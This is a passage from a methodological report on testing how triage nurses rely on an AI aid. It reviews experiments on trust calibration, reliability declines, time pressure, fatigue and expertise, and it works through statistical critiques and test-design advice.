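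*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), a study from Dalhousie University in Canada, examined slower changes in reliability. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The split was always 51 to 49, so the task was hard. In each of 300 trials, participants answered, saw an automated recommendation and then gave a final answer.

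For half of the participants, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, one step every 50 images. For the other half, it fell from 100% to 50%. No participants received feedback. The researchers measured trust with a slider every ten images and measured dependence by the switch rate.

Trust barely changed in either group. Dependence seemed to follow reliability, because the trends in the two groups differed significantly, but neither trend was significant alone and both were small. The estimated slopes imply that dependence rose by about 10 percentage points over the whole session in one group and fell by about 15 in the other, while the aid's accuracy changed by 50.

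Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. But a change in the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which people switch to the aid's answer, doesn't prove that they noticed a change in its reliability. Suppose someone is right on 70% of images alone, and switches in 60% of disagreements where the aid is right and 40% where it is wrong. If the aid is always right, their switch rate is 60%. If it is right half the time, it is wrong in 70% of disagreements, and their switch rate falls to 46% even though they respond to right and wrong advice just as before.

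A change in RAIR or 1 − RSR from one period of the test to the next would be a better sign of adjustment, because these measures count switches to right advice and switches to wrong advice separately.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Changing Automation*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the design with 80 people, who now learned the correct answer after every image. Contrary to their expectation, this feedback did not make trust follow reliability. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more than the other group trusted theirs, and continued to do so even as its accuracy fell to 50% and the other group's aid became perfect.

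Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, more strongly in the group that started with a perfect aid. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as a sign of complacency. They may be right, but they didn't measure dependence directly, and anyone who keeps using an aid will do worse as the aid becomes less accurate.

An earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues used the same kind of rise and fall in accuracy but gave no feedback, and trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving. These three similar experiments found three different patterns in trust, and average trust didn't follow the aid's accuracy in any of them. The participants may have been paying little attention, since Holland and colleagues had to exclude data from 59 of their 139 recruits, whose first answers were close to guessing. Nurses making real decisions might do better, but a tester still shouldn't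 rely on a trust slider to show whether people noticed a change.

### Early errors and unfamiliar cases

The Dalhousie result with feedback suggests that early experience of an aid can have a lasting effect on trust. To test this directly, the tester can give two groups the same number of wrong recommendations, early for one group and late for the other. The comparison is fairer if both groups rate their trust the same number of patients after the errors. A rating at the end of the test would be misleading, because the second group would have only just seen the errors.

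*When Algorithms Err* (2023) compared early and late errors and found that their timing no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions. Nurses who can reject any recommendation have a lot of control, so the timing of errors might matter less for them than for people who must either adopt or abandon an aid entirely.

Changing the kind of case is different from changing the AI's overall accuracy. In the chess and colour experiments, nothing about a case indicated that the AI was likely to get it wrong, so they can't show whether people would become more cautious with an unusual patient.

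A test of unfamiliar cases needs to separate how unusual the patient looks from how well the aid performs:

| | Aid stays accurate | Aid gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients look familiar | Normal performance | Do nurses notice errors without any clue? |
| Patients look unfamiliar | Do nurses reject good advice because the patient is unusual? | Do nurses become cautious before they have seen errors? |

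If the aid got worse for every unfamiliar patient in the test, nurses could pass by distrusting it whenever anything looked odd. They would then reject good advice for unusual patients whom the aid handles well.

Unfamiliar patients are also likely to be harder for the nurse, so the tester has to measure the nurse's unaided accuracy separately for each kind of patient. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with feedback, students were more likely to accept the chatbot's answer when they had less confidence in their own. A nurse faced with a rare condition may therefore rely most on the aid when it is least accurate.

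### Why people adjust late

Marusich, Files and colleagues, in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, describe three patterns in how trust changes. Trust carries over strongly from one moment to the next, people react more to failures than to successes, and their adjustments get smaller as they gain experience, so trust can lag well behind a change in the system. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies behind these patterns used systems with constant reliability. These studies are therefore better evidence about how people form trust than about how they revise it.

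Carry-over affects behaviour as well as ratings. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes experiments in which 80 people used an AI assistant in three task settings and rated their trust as they went. The last rating a person gave before a question correlated at between 0.80 and 0.95 with how often they then switched to the AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25. Much of the difference is probably because *Adjust for Trust* first averaged all the decisions made at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Its correlations show a clear average trend, but a rating may not predict one person's next choice nearly as well.

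As people gain experience with an aid, it makes sense for each new result to change their estimate of its accuracy less, as long as the aid stays the same. A nurse who has seen 200 recommendations, 180 of them right, shouldn't change their mind much because of one more. But if the aid's accuracy then falls to 70%, a nurse who judges it on its whole record will still think it is about 88% accurate after another 25 patients. The longer the good period before a drop, the slower this nurse will be to notice, so the tester should make that period long enough to resemble normal use.

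Reacting more strongly to failure than to success can help people respond quickly when an AI's reliability drops, but it makes their trust harder to regain when reliability recovers. Carnegie Mellon University describes a separate study in which people designed trusses (load-bearing frameworks) with an AI. Their confidence in the AI changed after poor performance but not after good performance. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 157 people planning their courses. A human adviser's errors lowered trust in the adviser, but an AI that corrected those errors gained no trust. This is only loosely related to an aid that recovers, because the failures were the adviser's and the successes were the AI's.

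To react appropriately to failure, people also need to attribute it correctly. *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that chess players' decisions to accept the AI's suggestions depended on their confidence in themselves, not in the AI. Players often blamed themselves for bad results and then relied even more on an AI that was performing badly.

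The feedback may have encouraged this. Players who accepted a bad suggestion were told only that "this move was disadvantageous", which they could easily take as a judgment on their own play, and players who rejected a bad suggestion never learned that it was bad. Telling nurses whether their first answer and the aid's recommendation were each right would make this mistake less likely. But if the hospital's normal feedback is as vague as the chess feedback, the test's feedback should be too.

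### How much evidence a careful observer needs

Some delay in noticing a decline in the aid's accuracy is unavoidable. Even a perfectly attentive nurse who learns whether each recommendation was right needs to see enough cases to distinguish a real drop, such as from 90% to 70%, from bad luck.

Errors are three times as common with the worse aid (30% against 10%), so each error triples the odds that the aid has declined. Each correct recommendation multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or 0.78, so cancelling out one error takes between four and five correct recommendations. Reacting more strongly to errors than to successes is therefore partly reasonable when an aid is usually right.

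The nurse could also use a simple rule, such as assuming the aid has got worse if it makes at least six errors in 25 patients.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm if the aid is still right on 90% | Chance of noticing if the aid is right on 70% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 errors in 20 patients | 4% | 76% |
| At least 6 errors in 25 patients | 3% | 81% |
| At least 8 errors in 40 patients | 4% | 94% |

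So it takes about 25 cases to have an 80% chance of noticing the decline, and about 40 to be nearly certain of noticing it, while keeping false alarms below 5%.

Earlier trust in the AI also increases the number of cases needed to detect a decline, even for someone who reasons perfectly. A nurse who starts out thinking a decline is as likely as not will need about 19 cases on average to become 95% sure of it, while one who starts out thinking the chance is only 5% will need about 38.

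A large drop is much easier to spot. When the chess AI went from 80% to 20% accuracy, each bad suggestion quadrupled the odds that its accuracy had fallen. A player who initially thought a decline was as likely as not, and could see how good each suggestion was, would have needed only three or four puzzles to be fairly sure. Most of the loss in the first five puzzles may therefore have been excusable, even where players would have done better alone. Performance in the last five puzzles is a better guide to how well they adapted.

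Without feedback, the nurse has to look for indirect signs, such as disagreeing with the aid more often. If the nurse is right on 80% of patients and makes mistakes unrelated to the aid's, the two will agree on 74% of patients when the aid is 90% accurate and 62% when it is 70% accurate. The nurse would need about 90 patients to have the same four-in-five chance of noticing. Even then, the nurse couldn't be sure whether the aid had got worse, because a tired nurse would also disagree with it more often.

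By these numbers, the four hours allowed in the triage requirement seem tight. In that time each nurse sees about 16 patients over 75, but results arrive an hour later, so the nurse knows the outcome for only 12. The aid's accuracy for this group has fallen from 90% to 60%. A nurse who takes four or more errors among those 12 as a sign of decline has a 77% chance of noticing it, so almost a quarter of nurses would miss it by chance even if they were perfectly attentive.

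That assumes they were already counting older patients separately. Across patients of all ages, the aid's accuracy falls only from 90% to 80%. A nurse who tracked only overall accuracy would need to see about 70 patients to have a similar chance of noticing the drop, which would take nearly seven hours, including the delay in results.

The hospital could pool the nurses' results instead of allowing more time. Four nurses working at the same pace see 12 older patients in 45 minutes, so software that combined their results by age group could raise a warning within two hours. If the hospital plans to use such a warning, the test should include it, with the same delay nurses would face on a real shift.

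## Adding time pressure, fatigue and other stress

If a perfectly attentive nurse reads the doctor's assessments of all 12 patients over 75 whose results arrive within the four hours that the triage requirement allows, the nurse has a 77% chance of noticing in that time that the aid has got worse for this age group. If a full waiting room leaves time to read only six assessments, and the nurse treats three or more errors among them as a sign of decline, the chance falls to 46%. Stress can therefore weaken people's response to a failing aid even if the stress does no visible harm while the aid works well.

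### Six stressors and how to check them

A stressor is a condition, such as time pressure or fatigue, that the tester adds and checks. "Stress" is too broad a term for planning a test, because a nurse who has ten seconds to decide and a nurse at the end of a night shift may make different kinds of mistakes. The last column of this table gives reasonable predictions, some of which may be wrong for a particular task.

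| Stressor | How to impose it | How to check that it took hold | Likely effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time to form a view | Reveal the recommendation a few seconds after the patient's details | Unaided accuracy falls, and nurses say they felt hurried | More, because nurses have a weaker view of their own |
| Less time to weigh the advice | Start a short countdown when the recommendation appears | Nurses decide faster and open fewer patient histories | Less if they have already answered, more if they haven't |
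| A second task | Have nurses answer phone messages while they sort patients | They do answer the messages, but more slowly than when they have nothing else to do | More, because checking takes attention |
| Lost sleep or a long shift | Hold sessions at the end of normal night shifts | Sleepiness ratings, and slower responses on a reaction-time test | More acceptance without checking, or less use of the aid |
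| Fear of evaluation | Tell nurses that a senior colleague will review their decisions | Anxiety ratings | Towards whichever answer seems easier to defend |
| Acute bodily stress | Have nurses hold a hand in ice water before the session | Heart rate, and the stress hormone cortisol in saliva | Hard to predict |

The check on the second task matters because a nurse can avoid the extra load by ignoring the phone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that human-factors research mostly links automation bias to doing several things at once, although it also occurs with a single task. The timing of a check on bodily stress matters because heart rate responds within seconds, but cortisol usually takes 20 minutes or more to peak. A saliva sample taken straight after the ice water would miss most of the cortisol response.

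A check also has to measure stress separately from reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) gave 20 programmers one hour and another 20 four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The study was meant to validate a new measure of reliance, so it assumed that time pressure raises reliance and looked for higher scores in the one-hour group. A triage tester can't make that assumption, because the test is meant to find out how pressure affects reliance.

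The right time limit depends on the task. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) compared limits of 15 and four seconds. For triage, the tester could time nurses in a relaxed pilot session and then set a limit that most of them would have exceeded. Even a fairly generous limit can hurry people. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), people took about 30 seconds to judge whether a hotel review was genuine when they had no limit, but 20 on average when they had a 30-second limit.

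Real shifts combine several stressors, whose effects may add up, amplify each other or partly cancel out. The requirement specifies the pace of the department's busiest shifts, so the main test should reproduce that pace, including the interruptions. If nurses fail the test, the tester can add one stressor at a time to find out which is responsible.

### Less time to look and less time to switch

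*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) varied the time people had to study a problem separately from the time they had to make the final decision. The effect of study time depended on the task. People with less time for the final decision tended to rely on the AI less.

The two-step protocol likely explains this result, which runs against the common expectation that a hurried person will accept whatever the machine offers. Someone who has already answered can keep that answer without further effort, whereas switching means reading the advice and comparing it with their own reasoning. A nurse who sees the recommendation beside the patient's details has no earlier answer to fall back on, so the quickest thing to do is accept it.

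*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that fits this explanation. Participants used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw this advice immediately, and others saw it after giving their own answer. Those under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another for the suggested time of 60 seconds per alien, with 20 more to revise an answer. Nothing happened if they exceeded the suggested time.

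In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without the clocks. A workable medicine earned half a mark. "Over-reliance" meant giving the AI's answer when that answer was wrong or only workable.

| | No clocks | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Score, advice shown immediately | 77% | 74% |
| Score, own answer first | 79% | 76% |
| Over-reliance, advice shown immediately | 41% | 59% |
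| Over-reliance, own answer first | 36% | 44% |
| Seconds per alien, advice shown immediately | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per alien, own answer first | 79 | 55 |

Time pressure increased over-reliance by 18 percentage points among people who saw the advice immediately, and by 8 points among those who answered before seeing it. A test that uses only the two-step protocol could therefore underestimate the effect of time pressure on a ward where nurses see the advice straight away.

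But much of the extra reliance may have been sensible. By the same scoring, the AI alone scored 70%, only four points more than an unhurried person working alone but 19 points more than a hurried one. The hurried participants who saw the advice immediately also got through about 29 aliens, compared with 16 for those without clocks, and their average score was only three points lower. Accepting a workable medicine to save half a minute is reasonable in this game, but accepting advice to save the same time in triage would be a bad choice if the advice were "can wait" and the patient needed a doctor at once.

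The tester should measure nurses' unaided accuracy under stress as well as in calm conditions. If a busy shift cuts a nurse's own accuracy from 80% to 55%, an aid whose accuracy has fallen to 60% is still slightly more likely to be right. A nurse who had no other way to tell which was right would be relying on the aid appropriately by continuing to follow it, and the hospital's problem would be the workload rather than the nurse's trust in the aid.

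In their other experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. Over-reliance on immediate advice rose from 51% to 56% with the clock, which was not statistically significant. Once people had worked against the clock, they kept up the faster pace after it disappeared, so the later blocks without it didn't show how people work when they aren't under pressure. Testing each nurse in both conditions takes fewer nurses, which helps when they are scarce, but this carry-over could hide the effect of pressure. It is safer to put different nurses in the calm and busy conditions.

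### Experts with a ten-second countdown

Most participants in these experiments had no professional skill to draw on, but Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a figure laboratories need before they run certain genetic tests. Two weeks later they judged the same images with advice from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

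To count automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. Of the 560 judgments the experts made with the AI, 38 (about 7%) replaced a right first judgment with the AI's wrong one. These cases were split evenly between judgments made with and without the countdown, but their errors averaged 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent but appeared to make it more severe.

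The 7% is a share of all judgments made with the AI, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The share must be higher among cases where an expert was right and then saw wrong advice, which is 1 − RSR. If there were 150 such cases, it would be 25%. The AI reduced the experts' average error, but at the threshold that matters for the DNA test, they changed 38 judgments from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right.

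Some of these changes might have happened without the AI. Someone who estimates 27% one day could easily say 23% two weeks later. A group that repeated the task without advice would have shown how often that happens.

With 28 participants, the study establishes some of these results much better than others. The equal counts of 19 errors in each condition are weak evidence that time pressure doesn't affect how often these errors occur. By a standard calculation that treats the judgments as independent, the counts are compatible with time pressure cutting the rate by almost half or nearly doubling it. Detecting a rise from 7% to 10% would take about 1,350 judgments in each condition, or 135 experts judging ten images each. A tester could use fewer judgments by choosing cases on which the AI is wrong and experts usually do well alone, since only those can produce this kind of error.

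The 8.4-point difference in severity is also uncertain, because it comes from the same 38 cases and the errors within each group varied widely. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 21 points, so it could be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues report the difference descriptively, without a significance test.

Their evidence on average reliance is stronger, because it uses almost all the judgments and compares each expert with themselves. They measured reliance by dividing the distance between an expert's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's figure. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives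 a similar rise, from 0.58 to 0.65, for the cases where wrong advice overturned a right judgment.

This measure ignores direction, though. Suppose an expert first says 30%, the AI says 50%, and the expert then says 20%. The expert has moved away from the advice, but the formula gives 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25, which looks like modest reliance. If a countdown makes estimates more erratic, the score can rise even if nobody gives the AI more weight. In a separate statistical model that accounts for direction, the AI's weight also grew, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More erratic first estimates could have produced some of that change too. The experts probably did rely on the AI a little more when hurried, but the size of the effect is unclear.

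The countdown itself had a modest effect, raising the experts' average error without the AI from 13.6 to 15.3 points. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists normally feel pressed by the number of specimens waiting, not by a time limit on each one. That is a good reason to use a queue of patients to create pressure in the triage test.

Time pressure could also matter when the expert and the AI make the same mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a companion study in pathology, examines this "false confirmation", in which a wrong AI answer reinforces a wrong human one. Testers who score only disagreements would miss this effect, but they could look for it by asking nurses how confident they are before and after the advice.

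### Money at stake

Haduong and Smith tried to create time pressure and performance pressure, the feeling that one's own results matter. They asked 302 people to judge hotel reviews before and after seeing advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. In the baseline condition, each right answer earned 50 cents. In another, each wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the timed condition, people earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Each participant went through all three conditions in random order.

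The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer weighing the advice. Contrary to what Haduong and Smith expected, people didn't use the AI any better. Their ability to keep a right answer when given wrong advice (RSR) fell by 6% when the AI gave no explanation and by 8% when it gave one written by ChatGPT. So longer decision times can confirm that nurses are taking the task seriously, but the tester shouldn't count them as a sign of better judgment.

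Under time pressure, RAIR and RSR both fell when the AI gave explanations, most clearly with ChatGPT's explanations. Haduong and Smith interpret the results as heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant did report going along with it when short of time. But heavier reliance should raise RAIR, because people would also switch to correct advice more often. If both measures fall, people are following correct advice less often and wrong advice more often. That suggests they have become worse at telling the two apart, and encouraging them to trust the AI less would not fix this.

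These results are noisy. Each participant judged eight reviews per condition, and the AI judged four of them correctly. People get only about 55% of such reviews right on their own, so a typical participant's RAIR in each condition depended on about two decisions. The order of conditions might also have affected the results, given the carry-over that Swaroop and colleagues found.

More recent work also suggests that raising the stakes doesn't make people suitably cautious. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people were paid for accuracy. In triage, saying "I don't know" would mean asking a doctor to look at the patient. Offering nurses that option in part of the test would show whether they use it less under pressure, when they may need it most.

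### Long shifts in an emergency department

A tired nurse can also leave the aid unopened. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial published in *Nature Medicine* that followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units over four weeks. Doctors in one unit could consult SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

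Each extra hour on shift cut by 28% the odds that a doctor would open the system. A doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift (odds of 1.5 to 1) would open it for 29% after four hours (odds of 1.5 × 0.72⁴, or about 0.4 to 1) and about 10% after eight hours.

Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but the trial can't separate fatigue from other causes because it didn't assign doctors to be tired or rested. In a doctor's eighth hour, the department may be fuller than in the first, and the doctor may already have consulted the system about the patients still waiting. Doctors also hand over patients at the end of the shift.

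Use also fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Yesil attributes this to shift fatigue as well, but tiredness within a shift can't by itself explain a decline from one week to the next unless the shifts got longer or the doctors never recovered between them. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors learned which patients the system helped with. They were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations, which suggests they were choosing when to open it.

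Because nearly all the sampled advice was good, the trial provides little evidence on whether tired doctors accept more wrong advice. It does reveal a gap in the usual two-step protocol, which shows the recommendation automatically, so a tired nurse can't ignore the aid the way these doctors did. If nurses will have to open the triage aid themselves, part of the test should require that too. The tester should then count the patients for whom nurses never opened it, because a nurse who stops opening the aid late in a shift avoids its mistakes but also loses its help.

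A controlled test of fatigue would compare the same nurses early and late in their shifts on similar patients. Half the nurses would do the early test first, and half the late test first. The aid's accuracy and the number of patients waiting should be the same each time, so that any change in how nurses use the aid is more likely to come from tiredness. The time of day would still differ, but comparing day and night shifts would help separate its effect from that of hours worked.

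### Crossing stress with the reliability shift

Testing stress separately from changes in an AI aid's reliability could give a hospital false confidence. Suppose a nurse sorts patients over 75 and, working alone, gets 80% of them right, whether calm or busy. The aid gets 90% right at first and 60% later, and its mistakes are unrelated to the nurse's. When calm, the nurse follows the aid in 60% of disagreements before its accuracy drops and in 20% after noticing the drop. When busy, the nurse follows it in 80% of disagreements throughout, because there is no time to keep track of results.

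| Correct decisions per 100 older patients | Aid right on 90% | Aid right on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Calm nurse | 86 | 76 |
| Busy nurse | 88 | 64 |

If the tester adds stress without changing the aid, stress seems to help slightly, because deferring to the aid more often works well while its advice is good. If the tester makes the aid worse but keeps the nurse calm, the nurse loses ten correct decisions. The tester could not predict from either result that a busy nurse loses 24 when the aid gets worse. The extra loss of 14 is the *interaction* between stress and the change in reliability, and only a *crossed* design, which includes all four combinations of the two, can measure it directly.

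Existing experiments mostly cover one half of this design. The chess study that Liu reanalysed changed the AI's reliability partway through without adding a stressor. Swaroop and colleagues, Haduong and Smith, and Rosbach and colleagues all added time pressure but kept their AIs' overall accuracy fixed. A master's thesis by van Rossum (2025) comes closer. Its 74 participants made perceptual judgments, with or without time pressure, using advice that was either 60% or 80% accurate and came from either an AI or a human. Comparing two levels of accuracy can show whether hurried people treat a poor adviser differently from a good one, but measuring how long they take to notice that a good adviser has become a poor one requires an unannounced change while they are already under stress. The evidence that stress slows adjustment to such a change is therefore much more indirect than the evidence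 that stress affects reliance.

The full version of the triage test needs four groups of nurses, one for each combination of calm or busy conditions and an aid that stays accurate or gets worse. The busy groups should be busy from the start, because if the pressure began when the aid started to get worse, the tester couldn't tell which change had affected the nurses' behaviour. The test needs the groups with a consistently accurate aid because busy nurses may tire and do worse towards the end of the session even if the aid stays accurate.

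Detecting an interaction with this design takes about four times as many people as detecting a difference of the same size between two halves of the sample, because the margin of error is twice as large for the same total number of participants. A hospital that can't recruit enough nurses could give all of them the declining aid and assign half to the busy condition. Each nurse's decisions before the decline would then serve as the comparison in place of the groups with a stable aid. This doesn't fully separate the effect of the decline from that of growing tiredness, but the nurses' unaided answers would show whether their own performance had dropped too.

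### Limits on stressing participants

The test should use cases from past patients, so that a stressed nurse's mistakes can't hurt anyone. Nurses also shouldn't care for patients right after a session that has exhausted them, or drive home after one that kept them awake.

A sensible upper limit is the stress of the job itself. Rosbach and colleagues did not need formal ethics approval because their experts did a routine task with minimal risk and knew what the study involved. That reasoning would apply more easily to a simulated busy shift than to ice water or a night without sleep, for which an ethics board would probably ask for medical screening. The requirement for the triage aid mentions only a fast pace of work, so there is little reason to use either. Testing nurses after their scheduled night shifts gives useful evidence about tiredness without making anyone lose extra sleep.

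Threats need limits too. Haduong and Smith deducted money for wrong answers but topped up anyone's pay that fell below $20 an hour. Fear of evaluation is harder to make safe when the employer runs the test, because a nurse may reasonably worry that a poor result will affect their career or that refusing to take part will look bad. The hospital can reduce this problem by having an outside team run the test and by receiving only group results itself. If the test includes a review by a senior colleague, that colleague should come from another hospital and not see participants' names.

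The consent form should also describe the pressure nurses will face and tell them they can stop at any time without losing pay. It is especially important to explain afterwards that the decline in the AI's reliability was planned, because nurses who accepted bad advice under pressure might otherwise blame themselves for errors the test was designed to produce.

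## Choosing participants, tasks and settings

A hospital that can't spare enough nurses for the triage test could recruit hundreds of people online within days. Most researchers also recruit novices. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did so, 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI.

Online volunteers are useful for finding confusing instructions. Whether their results say anything about nurses depends on how closely the test resembles the job.

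| What should match real use | What can go wrong if it doesn't | In the triage test |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Novices miss errors that a nurse would find absurd | Recruit nurses with at least a year's experience, as the requirement specifies |
| Unaided skill | Advice that helps a weak participant may be useless to a strong one | Measure nurses' accuracy without the aid on the same kinds of patient |
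| Stakes | People may accept advice carelessly when mistakes cost nothing | Copy the hospital's rules on who answers for a bad decision |
| The aid's error rate | Frequent errors put people on guard | Keep errors at 10% before the planned change |
| Plausibility of the errors | Absurd errors are easy to catch | Use mistakes the aid has really made |
| Visibility of outcomes | Instant answers teach people faster than the job does | Show the doctor's assessment an hour later |

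### Whether expertise protects people

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and the other half "lowly sensitive". The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

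| | Experiment 1: drug works (105 physicians) | Experiment 2: drug is useless (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "lowly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
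| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The labels influenced the physicians, who treated the two groups differently and rated the drug about 20 points higher for one. Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI.

That conclusion is a little too strong. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "lowly sensitive" ones. With so few patients, luck alone could easily make the two recovery rates differ by 20 percentage points, so a physician who began with some confidence in the AI had no compelling reason to abandon it. The physicians also gave the working drug to about 73% of patients and the useless one to about 58%, which suggests they learned something from the outcomes.

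The ratings in the second experiment look worse because a typical physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, and the two groups recovered at similar rates. But the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered in both. Some physicians may have reported that percentage without comparing it with the rate for untreated patients. This can't explain the lower ratings for the other group, whose treated patients recovered just as often.

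Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have treated the labels like an official protocol, which doctors learn to follow unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told participants whether the AI had been validated. They also couldn't use their medical knowledge, because the disease was invented. The experiments therefore show that being a doctor isn't enough to protect someone from wrong labels, but they can't show how doctors would do on familiar cases. A triage nurse might reject a "can wait" label because the patient is grey and sweating, and a test with invented illnesses would remove that clue.

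The tasks in the art and dermatology studies that Liu reanalysed draw on real knowledge, and the results at first suggest that this knowledge helps. When the advice was misleading, accuracy fell by 0.172 among the non-experts judging art but by only 0.071 among the dermatology participants, who also had a higher RSR (0.851 against 0.666).

This doesn't prove that expertise protects people. The two studies differed in their tasks as well as their participants, and Liu describes the gap as a descriptive difference only. Both groups started with almost the same accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong, 51.2% for art and 51.0% for dermatology, so the professionals had no visible initial advantage there. They also resisted both correct and incorrect advice. Their signal-detection bias against accepting advice was about 1.2, compared with 0.5 for the art group. The professionals may simply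 have been more stubborn or more confident.

To isolate the effect of experience, a tester has to give more and less experienced people the same cases and advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

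| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups scored within three points of each other when the suggestions were right, but the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only with good advice would therefore see little reason to prefer the experienced ones. The right suggestions presumably improved the scores in the middle column, so only part of the drop in each row is harm from bad advice. These results are still much better evidence that experience helps than the comparison of art with dermatology, and they also show how limited that help is.

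The relevant expertise can be more specific than a profession. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a survey of 50 general practitioners who assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI, only 10% disagreed with the AI when it was wrong. Those who knew some dermatology did better. For the triage test, a nurse with two years in the emergency department is a better participant than one with ten years in surgery.

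Training in AI isn't a substitute either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases. All could consult ChatGPT, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions given to some of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course didn't eliminate the harm from these errors, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether the course reduced it.

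### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

A simulation can include much of what an online task leaves out. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed an hourly dose of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw an AI's recommended doses and could revise the prescription.

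The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, including the first, and two were unsafe because they involved extreme doses. Sepsis has no agreed ideal dose, so the researchers first tested the cases with other doctors. These doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper.

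Doctors said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. Asking for help is sensible, but it isn't the same as spotting the danger, and doctors also asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations.

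Rates of 83% and 29% give a d′ of about 1.5 by the signal-detection formula, compared with roughly 0.4 for the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. These doctors were far better than most participants at telling good advice from bad. This was easier because the unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the researchers told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. Festor and colleagues accept that their cautious definition of "unsafe" may have inflated the share of unsafe doses that doctors stopped.

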